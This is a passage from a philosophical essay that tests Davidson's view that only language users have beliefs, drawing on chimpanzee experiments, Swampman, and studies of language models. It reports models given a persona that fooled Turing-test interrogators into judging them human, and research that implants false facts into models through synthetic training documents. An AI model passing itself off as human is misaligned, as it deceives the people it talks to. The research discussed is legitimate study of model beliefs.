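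This goes further than Tinklepaugh's experiment, in which the monkey saw a banana that really was hidden under the cup. Here the noise came from a stone all along, so a chimpanzee that took it for the sound of food was wrong from the beginning. It changed its choice when it found out what was wrong with its evidence, which satisfies the middle reading if the switch has no simpler explanation.

### What the chimpanzees might have learned instead

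Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, are sympathetic to the idea that animals reflect on reasons, but they argue that the usual experiments can't show it. An animal normally learns that a source is unreliable by being misled several times, and those disappointments may directly weaken its habit of following the source.

In a 2015 experiment by Takaoka and colleagues, a person pointed dogs to the container with food, then sometimes pointed to the empty one, then pointed correctly again. In the last phase, the dogs tended not to follow this person's pointing, but they did tend to follow a newcomer's. They may have judged the first person unreliable. Or they may have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, while keeping their general habit of following people's gestures.

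In another experiment, Krachun and colleagues used lenses that made a small grape look bigger than a large one. After several disappointments, chimpanzees began to choose the grape that looked smaller. Niederl and Virányi point out that the chimpanzees could have learned a rule about which grape to avoid without any idea that things can look different from how they are.

In a footnote, Niederl and Virányi extend their complaint to the experiments by Schleihauf and colleagues. They say that the new evidence overrode the old and made it irrelevant, instead of undermining it. A chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of a box may conclude that the box held a stone and no food, in which case the stone would be ordinary contrary evidence.

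The leaf is a partial answer to this. If the chimpanzees had assumed that whatever came out of the box was all it contained, they should have abandoned it as often after a leaf as after a stone. But chimpanzees eat leaves, so they may have found a leaf more promising than a stone whatever they thought about the noise. The visual version helps because it involved no leaves or stones, though the two versions could have different simple explanations.

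A better control would swap the two kinds of undermining evidence. The experimenter could let a chimpanzee see food in a box and then take out a stone, or let it hear a rattle and then reveal a picture of an apple. Neither discovery should give the chimpanzee much reason to switch boxes, because a stone doesn't explain away the sight of food and a picture doesn't explain away a rattle. If stones and pictures merely made chimpanzees avoid a box, they would switch anyway. The first trial would be especially informative, since by the tenth a chimpanzee could have learned that a stone means the food is in the other box.

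Niederl and Virányi suggest a different test, in which an animal chooses between a transparent tunnel and an opaque one to reach food. Normally it has no reason to prefer either, but a watching competitor gives it a reason to take the opaque one. The animal would learn about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately. If it then took the opaque tunnel the first time all three came together, it couldn't be following a habit learned from that combination.

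Other animals have done less well with unreliable sources. In *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), Blakey and colleagues tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One person always indicated where the reward was, and another was right only half the time. Both signalled by crouching, lifting something or making a sound, so that the experimenters could see whether subjects distrusted the unreliable person even when that person used a new signal. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the two people in the way the researchers had predicted. Keeping track of people over many trials is harder than noticing a stone, so this failure doesn't contradict the result with chimpanzees. Few people would conclude from it that two-year-olds have no beliefs.

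### When another chimpanzee chooses differently

Another experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* comes close to Davidson's story of the two people and the lion. A chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and a competitor then chose the other one. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it couldn't see what the evidence was. It changed its choice more often when it had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true.

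The mismatch in Davidson's story doesn't show who is wrong, but these chimpanzees seem to have decided sensibly, by following whoever had the better evidence. If so, they did more than the bird that leads people to honey.

The result is weaker than the others, however. Chance would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. The two conditions also differ in both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee with no evidence has little reason to stick to its first choice, so it might switch more readily whatever the competitor had seen. To test whether the competitor's evidence mattered, we would have to change only that evidence.

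### What Davidson would still ask for

Davidson could first object to the phrase "belief revision". Melis and Monsó say that no comparative psychologist has directly tested whether animals have beliefs, because the field assumes they do. If so, "the chimpanzee revised its belief" is partly a way of describing the switch, and describing it that way isn't evidence that the chimpanzee had a belief. The objection is fair, but researchers can still ask whether any explanation without beliefs would have predicted the same choices.

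He would also ask what the chimpanzee believed. Christopher Krupenye, who ran the earlier experiment with apes and a man in costume, has a similar doubt. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, he agrees that the new results suggest reflection but is agnostic about its content, because it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a proposition. The chimpanzees might think mainly in pictures. But like the dog at the oak, the chimpanzee was wrong on any likely description of its thought, since a stone is not an apple, a fruit or something good to eat.

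Davidson has a better objection to the claim that the chimpanzees satisfy the strong reading. They may have thought only about the contents of the box. A chimpanzee heard a noise that food could make, saw a stone that could also make it, and no longer had a reason to prefer that box. It could reason this way without thinking about its own beliefs or thinking "I was wrong". This objection challenges Engelmann's claim that it is very hard to explain what the chimpanzees did without some notion of reflection, and Melis and Monsó's view that responding to undermining evidence takes thoughts about evidence.

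This argument has force because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. But it only shows that the chimpanzee may lack the concept of belief. To conclude that the chimpanzee has no beliefs, Davidson needs the further principle that every believer has that concept. The experiment gives a reason to doubt this principle, because the chimpanzee seems to have an expectation based on evidence and gives it up when the evidence fails. The philosopher Frank Hofmann considers an argument that a creature must have the concept of belief to respond to reasons, because reasons can be undermined in this way. He rejects this argument and holds that some rational creatures respond to reasons without reflecting on them. If Davidson answered that such responses can't involve belief because the animal has no idea of a false belief, he would be restating his view.

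Davidson's view of people makes that answer harder to defend, because he allows that an observer could see a person change her mind in response to new observations. The chimpanzee that leaves the box after seeing the stone appears to do the same. Davidson would have to say what the observer could find in the person but not in the chimpanzee. If he says it is speech, he is relying on the step from objective truth to language, for which he admitted he had no argument.

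Davidson could instead say that the chimpanzee's behaviour isn't varied enough, because choosing between boxes is a small part of a chimpanzee's life. Researchers could answer this objection by finding other signs that apes treat their own judgements as open to error.

There is already some evidence of this. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, apes received new evidence that conflicted with their earlier evidence and was equally strong. They looked again, starting with the place where they had originally thought the food was, instead of simply adopting the new view. They may have compared the two pieces of evidence and recognized that either could be misleading. Apes looked again more in response to conflicting physical evidence than to disagreement from a peer, while young children showed the opposite pattern. If the apes were checking their earlier judgement,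 they seem to have relied on one another less than Davidson would expect.

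## A computer that answers questions well

A computer that answers questions in good English can produce any number of sentences about stones and boxes, though it may never have come across either. The chimpanzees on Ngamba Island, by contrast, chose sensibly but couldn't say what they thought was in the boxes. Davidson holds that only creatures with language have beliefs, but he argues in two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation" (*Problems of Rationality*, pp. 77–99), that good answers alone can't show that a computer thinks.

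Davidson sees no reason in principle why people couldn't build an object that reasons, believes and acts, since a person is also a physical object that works according to physical laws. He wants to know what such an object would need, and how anyone could tell that it had it.

### What Turing hid from the interrogator

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In Davidson's simplified version, an interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight. The woman tries to help him work out which is which, and the computer is programmed to mislead him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in five minutes. Davidson thought this was probably right, but he was more interested in what the game could show. He points out that any object can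 play it, even a pebble, which would never reply but might sometimes be mistaken for an especially uncooperative woman.

Turing hid the players because he thought a machine's looks and voice had nothing to do with whether it could think. Davidson sympathizes. If he learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would still believe that his friend could think. If the friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would change his mind about what people can be made of, not about whether his friend was a person. In the second essay he extends this to reconstituted orange juice, provided it could do the same work as a brain.

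Some critics complained that Turing relied too much on outward behaviour. Davidson defends him by arguing that if outward evidence could never show that a machine thinks, it could never show that other people do either. But Davidson objects that the game hides too much of that evidence.

### Two changes to the test

Davidson first removes the woman. With her there, the result depends partly on her cleverness and on tricks that might fool even a shrewd interrogator for a while. More importantly, something could think and still be easy to tell apart from a person. So the interrogator now questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

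We can usually see that a stranger on a train has thoughts without knowing what any of them are. But the interrogator can see only words on a screen, so he can discover *that* the object thinks only by discovering *what* it thinks, and for that he has to know what it means by its words.

Suppose the computer's grammar is perfect and its answers fit the questions and show an apparent knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but the thought may be someone else's. A hidden person could be typing them, though the experimenters can rule this out by truthfully telling the interrogator that the object works on its own. It is harder to rule out that the thought is the programmer's. She knows English and which animals are dogs. She might have written a program that links the word "dog" to "barks", "puppy" and thousands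 of other words, while nothing in the machine links the word to dogs. The answers would then have a meaning, much as the sentences in a phrase book do, but the machine would mean nothing by them.

Davidson describes this as a difference between syntax, which concerns how words relate to one another, and semantics, which concerns how they relate to the world. He illustrates it with a man counting sheep to fall asleep. A few goats slip in, and the drowsy man can't remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still list the sheep as animals 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. But he can't use the list to classify a thirteenth animal or to say that goats have horns. Similarly, someone who knows a machine's program can identify every sentence it might produce without being able to say which ones are true.

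Davidson says that knowing a machine's program won't tell us what the machine thinks, or whether it thinks. Similarly, someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know all the copy's chemistry and still have no idea what it was thinking. Davidson explicitly declines to conclude that a machine that runs a program can't mean anything.

The interrogator needs evidence that the object uses its words to refer to things, that what it says is true of those things, and that it knows the truth conditions of its sentences. Davidson makes nearly the same demand four years later in the passage about the sun. His second change to the test therefore brings the object into view, so that the interrogator can watch it deal with things they can both see. If the object says "The sun has come out" when someone opens the blinds, then takes this back after seeing the floodlight outside, the interrogator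 has begun to learn what it means by "sun".

So the object's body matters. The object has to respond to many of the same features of the world that the interrogator does, for the reasons Davidson gives in his account of triangulation. It needn't have the same senses, since blind people perceive the same tables and chairs as everyone else. But great differences in size, movement or ability to show feeling would limit how much the two could understand each other. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Davidson allows that artificial skin may not matter, but he thinks the question is less settled than Turing supposed.

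Davidson accepts that we understand letters from people we have never met. He explains that we know they are people, so we assume they learned their words in the usual way, among the things the words stand for. If a correspondent of ten years turned out to be a machine, we would have to ask how it had acquired its words. The same sentence can therefore be good evidence of belief when it comes from a person and poor evidence when it comes from a computer. This difference need not be prejudice, because the strength of evidence often depends on what we know about its source. For example, a clock that reads noon is evidence of the time only if we have reason to think it is running.

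### The 8:30 to London

In the second essay, Davidson asks what we would have to add to the computers of his day before they could have beliefs. His example is a flight that leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. A traveller can learn this from a computer, but Davidson denies that the computer knows it, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week.

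Davidson treats desire the same way. To play chess, a player must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and that requires some idea of rules and of games in general. Ordinary desires also compete with one another and fade after repeated disappointment, whereas a chess program has nothing that competes with winning.

This holism also made it hard to attribute beliefs to the dog at the oak, but it is less of an obstacle for a computer. Davidson says it would be easy to add the facts about flights and Tuesdays to the computer's memory, and that in principle one could add anything else. Current chatbots can explain where Turin is and what a traveller should do if she misses the plane. If computers in 1990 lacked only a large stock of connected information, engineers have since supplied much of it.

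Davidson would still distinguish a system that stores information for *our* use from one that has the information itself. He thinks we can find out which kind this computer is only by trying to interpret what it does as we would interpret a person, which means finding it largely reasonable. Someone who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu should also believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and if too many connections like this fail, we no longer have beliefs to interpret. If an airline tells the computer that a flight has been cancelled, and the computer goes on sending travellers to the airport at seven, it is hard to say that the computer believes anything about the flight.

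### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the object is now in the open, has a camera, and says "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. The interrogator finds that it uses the word "dog" just as he does. Davidson thinks the interrogator still can't tell what the object means by the word, because he doesn't know how it came to use the word that way. A person has normally learned to use it from experience of dogs. But if the object is a computer, an engineer may have built it to use the word this way, relying only on the engineer's own knowledge of dogs.

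Davidson adapts an example from Hilary Putnam to explain why the past matters. A woman who has never seen or heard of a dog grew up among animals that look exactly like dogs, which Davidson calls cogs. She calls them "dogs". One day she meets a real dog and says, "That's a dog." She behaves just as we would, so nothing she does at that moment reveals an error. But what she says is false, because her history makes her word mean cog.

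Davidson concludes from this that a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by "dog", and adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. Thought and meaning, he says, "require a history of a particular sort". Someone born after the American Civil War ended can't remember it, however much she has heard about it. He admits it is unclear exactly what history each kind of thought needs. The connection can be indirect, since most of us have never met a squid but learned the word through a chain of people leading back to someone who had.

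The second half of his conclusion doesn't follow from the cog example, though. The woman means something different from us by "dog", but she still means something. A robot that had spent two years carrying parcels around a warehouse might not know what a dog is and still mean something by "parcel". To show that a machine means *nothing*, Davidson needs to say that it has no suitable history with anything.

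Judging by the survival robot on page 4 of Davidson's 1994 lecture, a suitable history wouldn't be enough either. The robot has senses, defensive strategies and the ability to learn, so after a year outdoors it would have had plenty of contact with storms and rivals. Davidson says that none of this amounts to thought, and the robot's mistakes are mistakes only from its designers' point of view.

His remark about the designers fits poorly with his claim that origin doesn't matter. If an identical robot came together by chance, it would have no designers, and so would make no mistakes by their standard, but it would be no closer to thinking or further from it. So something else must keep the robot from thinking. Davidson goes on to say that the robot can't think because it has no idea of the difference between how things seem and how they are. A designer who wanted to build a thinking robot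 would have to give it a way to acquire that idea.

### A man made by lightning

Davidson himself invented the hardest case for the history requirement. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he calls Swampman, walks to his house, seems to recognize his friends, and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. No one can tell the difference. But Davidson says that Swampman can't *re*cognize anyone, because he has never met anyone. He didn't learn the word "house" by encountering houses, so the sound has no meaning when he makes it. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could mean anything or have any thoughts.

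Davidson says in a note that an accidental or artificial origin isn't the problem. Swampman only needs time to acquire a history of dealing with things.

Suppose Swampman looks in a drawer for the house keys on his first evening, finds it empty and says, "I thought I'd left them here." In anyone else, this would be excellent evidence of a false belief on every reading, including the strong one, but Davidson has to deny that Swampman believed anything about the keys. A month later, Swampman says the same thing in the same way about keys he has used every day. Davidson can now say that he had a false belief, although someone who watched both scenes could not see what Swampman had gained.

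This result is uncomfortable for Davidson, who thinks that beliefs are what an interpreter could find. Ludwig raised a similar difficulty with Robin, the duplicate on the desert island. Davidson can reply that the right behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for belief, and that an interpreter who knew everything relevant would know about the lightning. That reply is consistent, but it requires an interpreter to study a creature's past as well as its actual and potential behaviour, and the passage about the sun mentions only the behaviour.

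Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that the disagreement about Swampman is not just about words. She contrasts it with William James's story of some campers who argued about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The man had circled a tree, but the squirrel had kept to the far side of the trunk, so that its belly always faced him. He had gone round it in one sense but not in another. Human beings resemble one another because they belong to a species whose members copy their genes from earlier members, so we can learn about most people by studying a few. Swampman resembles Davidson but has no such connection to the rest of us, so she thinks we can't learn about him from human psychology.

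Millikan thinks Swampman lacks an evolutionary history as well as the personal history that concerned Davidson. On her view, this means that none of his organs has a function, and thinking is no more what his brain is for than any other use it could be put to. Nothing therefore determines whether he uses it correctly, and Millikan concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely. Gaining a month of personal history wouldn't change this. But someone who asks whether Swampman believes the keys are in the drawer may not care which science he belongs to. Her argument also makes his origin decisive, although Davidson had wanted to set origin aside.

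### Which thoughts, or any thoughts

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that a machine doesn't think merely because it gives the right answers, but rejects Davidson's reason. He imagines that a sandstorm happens to assemble Robo-John, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John. Kuczynski grants that when Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he can't be talking about Plato, because nothing connects him with Plato. But Kuczynski says this shows only that Robo-John can't think *about* certain things, not that he can't think.

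He supports this with the example of a brain kept alive in a vat. It can't think about Socrates, but it can dream. When it dreams of a pink elephant, it has no particular elephant to think about, yet it still seems to grasp that a four-legged creature is moving around. It can understand what a leg is without any contact with legs, because it only needs to know what legs do. He also thinks it would be absurd to say that interacting with your surroundings makes you a better mathematician than an identical brain in a vat.

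Dreams give the objection less support than they seem to, because people who dream of pink elephants have seen pink things and large animals. The objection requires an example of a brain that has never had contact with the world, and Davidson can ask what makes such a brain's thought about legs a thought about *legs*. If the answer is that it knows legs are for walking, he can ask the same about walking. Mathematics is a more promising example, because Davidson says only that ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects require contact with objects of that sort. But he would probably doubt, on holistic grounds, that anything could believe truths about numbers without believing anything about things one can count.

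Even so, the argument about cogs has a gap, because it moves from *which* thoughts someone has to *whether* they have any. Davidson's examples of the woman, the Civil War and the house are all about what someone can mean or remember. They make it plausible that history helps determine what a thought is about. To conclude that Swampman has no thoughts, Davidson must also assume that every one of Swampman's concepts fails in the same way.

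As a second defence, Kuczynski argues that if a brain with no history grasps no propositions, then intelligence must be something other than skill with propositions, because a duplicate of Einstein's brain obviously isn't stupid. Davidson could easily accept this. He already allows that creatures can be clever without having beliefs, and the duplicate would be another example.

### Seventy-three per cent

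Several programs have now passed something close to Turing's original game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. In a later study, 205 more online participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each.

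Some of the language models received only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a "persona", which told them to write like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the person. Random guessing would have given about 50 per cent.

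| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
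| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Turing's figure of 30 per cent is a low threshold, since ELIZA came close to it with the online participants.

Davidson noticed that Turing doesn't say what to make of a computer that interrogators regularly prefer to the woman. It seems to win, but one could also say that it has failed to imitate her. Jones and Bergen consider the same puzzle and answer that real people also differ in how human they seem. On their account, interrogators compare each player with their own idea of what people and machines are like. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought a modern program wouldn't be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

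Davidson's main objection would apply even if the interrogators had been much shrewder, because they still saw only text. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective ways to catch a program. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. People who had felt the wind wrote those descriptions, so a good answer about it doesn't settle whether the model means anything by "wind". The researchers also gave the models recent news and, for the games with students, the current list of psychology courses, so a model that named the right course would have been repeating information the researchers had supplied.

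The students were harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus slang and where to have lunch. Davidson would expect a shared world to help, though the players could only write about it. Extending the game from five minutes to fifteen gave interrogators nearly three times as many messages, but they still could not see what the words were connected to.

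Failing the test would settle just as little about whether a machine thinks. Davidson removed the human competitor partly because something that thinks might still be easy to tell from a person. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without the persona and won most of them with it. An instruction to adopt a persona and use slang could hardly have given it the ability to think, whether or not it has any beliefs.

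## Language models trained on false statements

GPT-4.5 wrote like a young introvert because researchers told it to, and nobody would conclude that it believed it was young. We need similar caution when inferring beliefs from language models' statements about the world. Many of these statements are false, but a false statement is evidence of a false belief only if whoever produced it took it to be true.

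*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model produces a sentence. The model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word, and changes these numbers in a series of steps called layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

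A language model can produce a false sentence without having a false belief. If someone asks for the birthday of an obscure botanist, the model gives a date because a date normally follows such a question, even if nothing in the model favours that date over others. An experimenter can often detect this kind of guess by repeating the question and comparing the answers. A model can also imitate a speaker. If it is continuing a pamphlet by someone who thinks the earth is flat, the most likely next sentence is false, and the model may write it without believing it, as a novelist might. A model may also assert a statement that its internal activity marks as false.

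Knowing in advance which false belief to look for helps rule out these explanations. Animal researchers arrange this by swapping food or hiding a stone in a box, and researchers studying a language model can do it by changing what the model has learned.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to say that the right temperature for baking cakes is 450°F (232°C), though American recipes usually call for about 350°F (177°C). They then tried to find out whether the model believed this. Their study is the closest experimental counterpart to Davidson's test of believing falsely.

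The researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false statement is true, including background, reasons and consequences. They used a language model to generate many kinds of documents that took this world for granted, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. They then continued the training of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They tested 24 false statements, one at a time. They compared this method with giving the model a persuasive instruction, the best of 20, and with directly editing the part of the model associated with a fact.

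To measure generality, the researchers set tasks where the false statement mattered but wasn't mentioned. They asked the cake model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on the documents and models given only an instruction usually gave answers that fitted the false statement. Editing mostly failed, because it often changed one aspect of a fact without changing what followed from it.

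To test whether the models would keep the false statement when challenged, the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the statement, and had a second model argue with them over four turns. The instructed models often gave up the statement, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some argued back. More reasoning made little difference. In a further test with six statements, a trained Qwen3-32B model mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

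The researchers used probes, which are small separate programs that learn to predict something about a statement, such as whether it is true, from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on true and false statements of general knowledge. In models trained on the documents, the probes mostly classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false. But the probes did the same in the instructed models, which often gave up the statement under pressure, so a probe of this kind can't establish belief on its own.

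The researchers therefore tried a harder test, implanting 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training new probes to tell the implanted falsehoods from truths. The results depended on how plausible the false statement was.

| Kind of false statement | Example | Under challenge | Did the harder probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No |
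| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly kept | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because many of these false events were already plausible to the original model. The harder probes may also have detected something other than disbelief, such as traces of the expressions of surprise that were more common in the generated documents than in ordinary web text.

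The model trained on a false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticize a passage stating that law, it could identify the law as false. This looks more like reasoning from a supposition than like belief. One of the harder probes also relied partly on a pattern of activity that occurs with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted statements as suppositions.

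### Holding on and letting go

The cake model meets part of Davidson's demand better than the dog or the chimpanzees do. He wanted a creature to show that it understands the concepts in a belief beyond the belief itself, and the model connects its false statement with ovens, safety rules and budgets in tasks very different from its training documents. But all this evidence is text, so it doesn't settle his question about whether the model means anything by "cake".

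The cake model is a good candidate for the weak reading of "believe falsely", which requires only a state that represents something as so when it isn't. The middle reading is harder to apply because it requires the ability to detect and correct such a state, whereas Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of belief. It is reasonable to resist mere pressure, as a baker who has used 350°F for years might when a stranger asks whether she is sure. But the researchers also told the model, truthfully, that it had just learned something false. This was undermining evidence, like the stone that came out of the chimpanzee's box, and it only slightly reduced the model's agreement with the false statements.

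A person might also ignore such a warning if she had no reason to trust its source. A better test would give the model good and bad reasons to change its answer in otherwise similar conversations. If temperature records from fifty bakeries changed its answer and a stranger's insistence did not, it would seem to be responding to evidence. If neither changed its answer, its firmness would be weaker evidence of belief.

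Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to implant false statements without retraining a model for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false statements. Before each document, they put the statement it assumed between special markers, to teach the model to treat any statement there as fact. They then gave it new statements. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new statement without mentioning its source 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 statements raised this to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86. But when challenged, this model abandoned the statements more often than models trained on a single statement each.

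Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's internal activity into words and counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these terms appeared much more often when the statement between the markers was false. They rarely appeared in the retrained model, which counts against the suggestion that it was asserting something it had marked as false. By "believes", Sutradhar and Roger mean only that the model behaves as if it believes, and they say that behaviour alone can't prove more. In a second stage, they rewarded the model for not mentioning a statement's source, and they acknowledge that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the source without changing how much it believed the statement.

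The same study found that models trained on a single false statement became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or the Ondari River. If a man came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F and also became less sure that Hogwarts is fictional, we would suspect that he hadn't simply changed his mind about cakes. Davidson's holism would lead us to expect changes in his beliefs about ovens, but not about Hogwarts.

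### Taking back a wrong answer

Chatbots often admit mistakes in words like those of the child who mistook a bull for a cow, especially after a user complains. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied how often models admit mistakes without prompting.

Researchers asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it gives a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. They collected wrong answers that the model had enough information to recognize as wrong, and let the model continue writing.

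| Model | Wrong answers retracted, questions about birthplace and profession | Wrong answers retracted, questions about famous people's parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 26% | 15% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |

The researchers trained probes on ordinary quiz questions and applied them at the moment the model finished its answer. The probes predicted whether the model would retract the answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The model's activity at that moment therefore often resembled its activity for a correct answer, even though the model could answer the direct question correctly.

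When Yang and Jia next pushed this activity towards the pattern for wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70 per cent of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing it the other way led the models to retract almost none. This makes it harder to dismiss the retractions as mere imitation of people who admit mistakes, because whether a model takes an answer back depends partly on an internal state that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

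It is less clear what the model believed about Clinton. Yang and Jia say that its momentary belief conflicted with its stored knowledge. If a person gave the same two answers, we would probably say she had spoken too quickly, and would expect her to correct herself once she thought about where Clinton was born. The models had the relevant information and usually didn't use it, which counts against them on the middle reading. But these results don't cover models that reason at length before answering. Yang and Jia left those out because such models retract often but also explore alternatives unnecessarily.

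### A fact and its neighbours

If Davidson's holism is right, a correct answer with no connection to the speaker's other answers should be poor evidence of belief. Two studies from 2026 examined how much such connections matter in language models.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. One asked for the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, and the model always answered Marcelo Viana. When other speakers in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis, it changed its answer. Across all 995 questions, misleading context reduced its accuracy from 100 to 33.8 per cent. So even perfect consistency doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer when the context is misleading.

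The researchers then built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, or neighbours, that a model should also get right if it has more than an isolated answer. They tested four models on facts the models had answered with perfect consistency. They compared the 35 per cent of facts whose neighbours a model knew best with the 35 per cent whose neighbours it knew worst.

| Model | Fall in accuracy under social pressure, neighbours known best | Fall in accuracy under social pressure, neighbours known worst |
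|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

These results fit Davidson's view. A model that always names Viana but gets the facts about him wrong is like a pupil who has memorized an answer for a quiz. Davidson would go further and deny that the pupil believes anything about the Union unless she knows roughly what it is. The study can't settle whether he is right, since it shows only that connected answers are harder to change.

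Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured connections from the inside. A model may give equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". But if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. The researchers used probes to sort statements into those a model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it takes no view. For a believed statement P, they then considered every other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve:

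stability of P = (number of statements x for which the probability of P, given x, stays above the threshold for belief) ÷ (number of statements x)

If P stayed above the threshold alongside 150 of 200 such statements, its stability would be 0.75. The study covered 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. Strength of belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. Among beliefs of similar strength, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject.

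The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. This could mean that the models' beliefs form similar networks, but Dies and colleagues point out that the pattern could also come from the statements themselves or from how the probes measure them.

### Four standards for a belief in a model

These experiments raise the question of what a probe has to find before we call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour is a poor place to start with language models. An economist can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering her bets, but a model can't receive the winnings, and we don't know whether it would want them. We can, however, inspect all of a model's internal activity. They therefore propose four standards for counting a representation inside a model as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser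 degree.

Accuracy requires that the representation mostly match the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We require this because we want beliefs to explain why models do so well at their tasks. But accuracy isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that identified true statements more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in simple sentences.

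Coherence requires that a representation marking "Paris is in France" as true should also mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and that it should treat "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Uniformity requires the same kind of representation for cities, numbers and anything else, so that researchers can find out what a model believes on subjects where they don't already know the answer. The pattern that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities, which is weak evidence that current models fail this standard.

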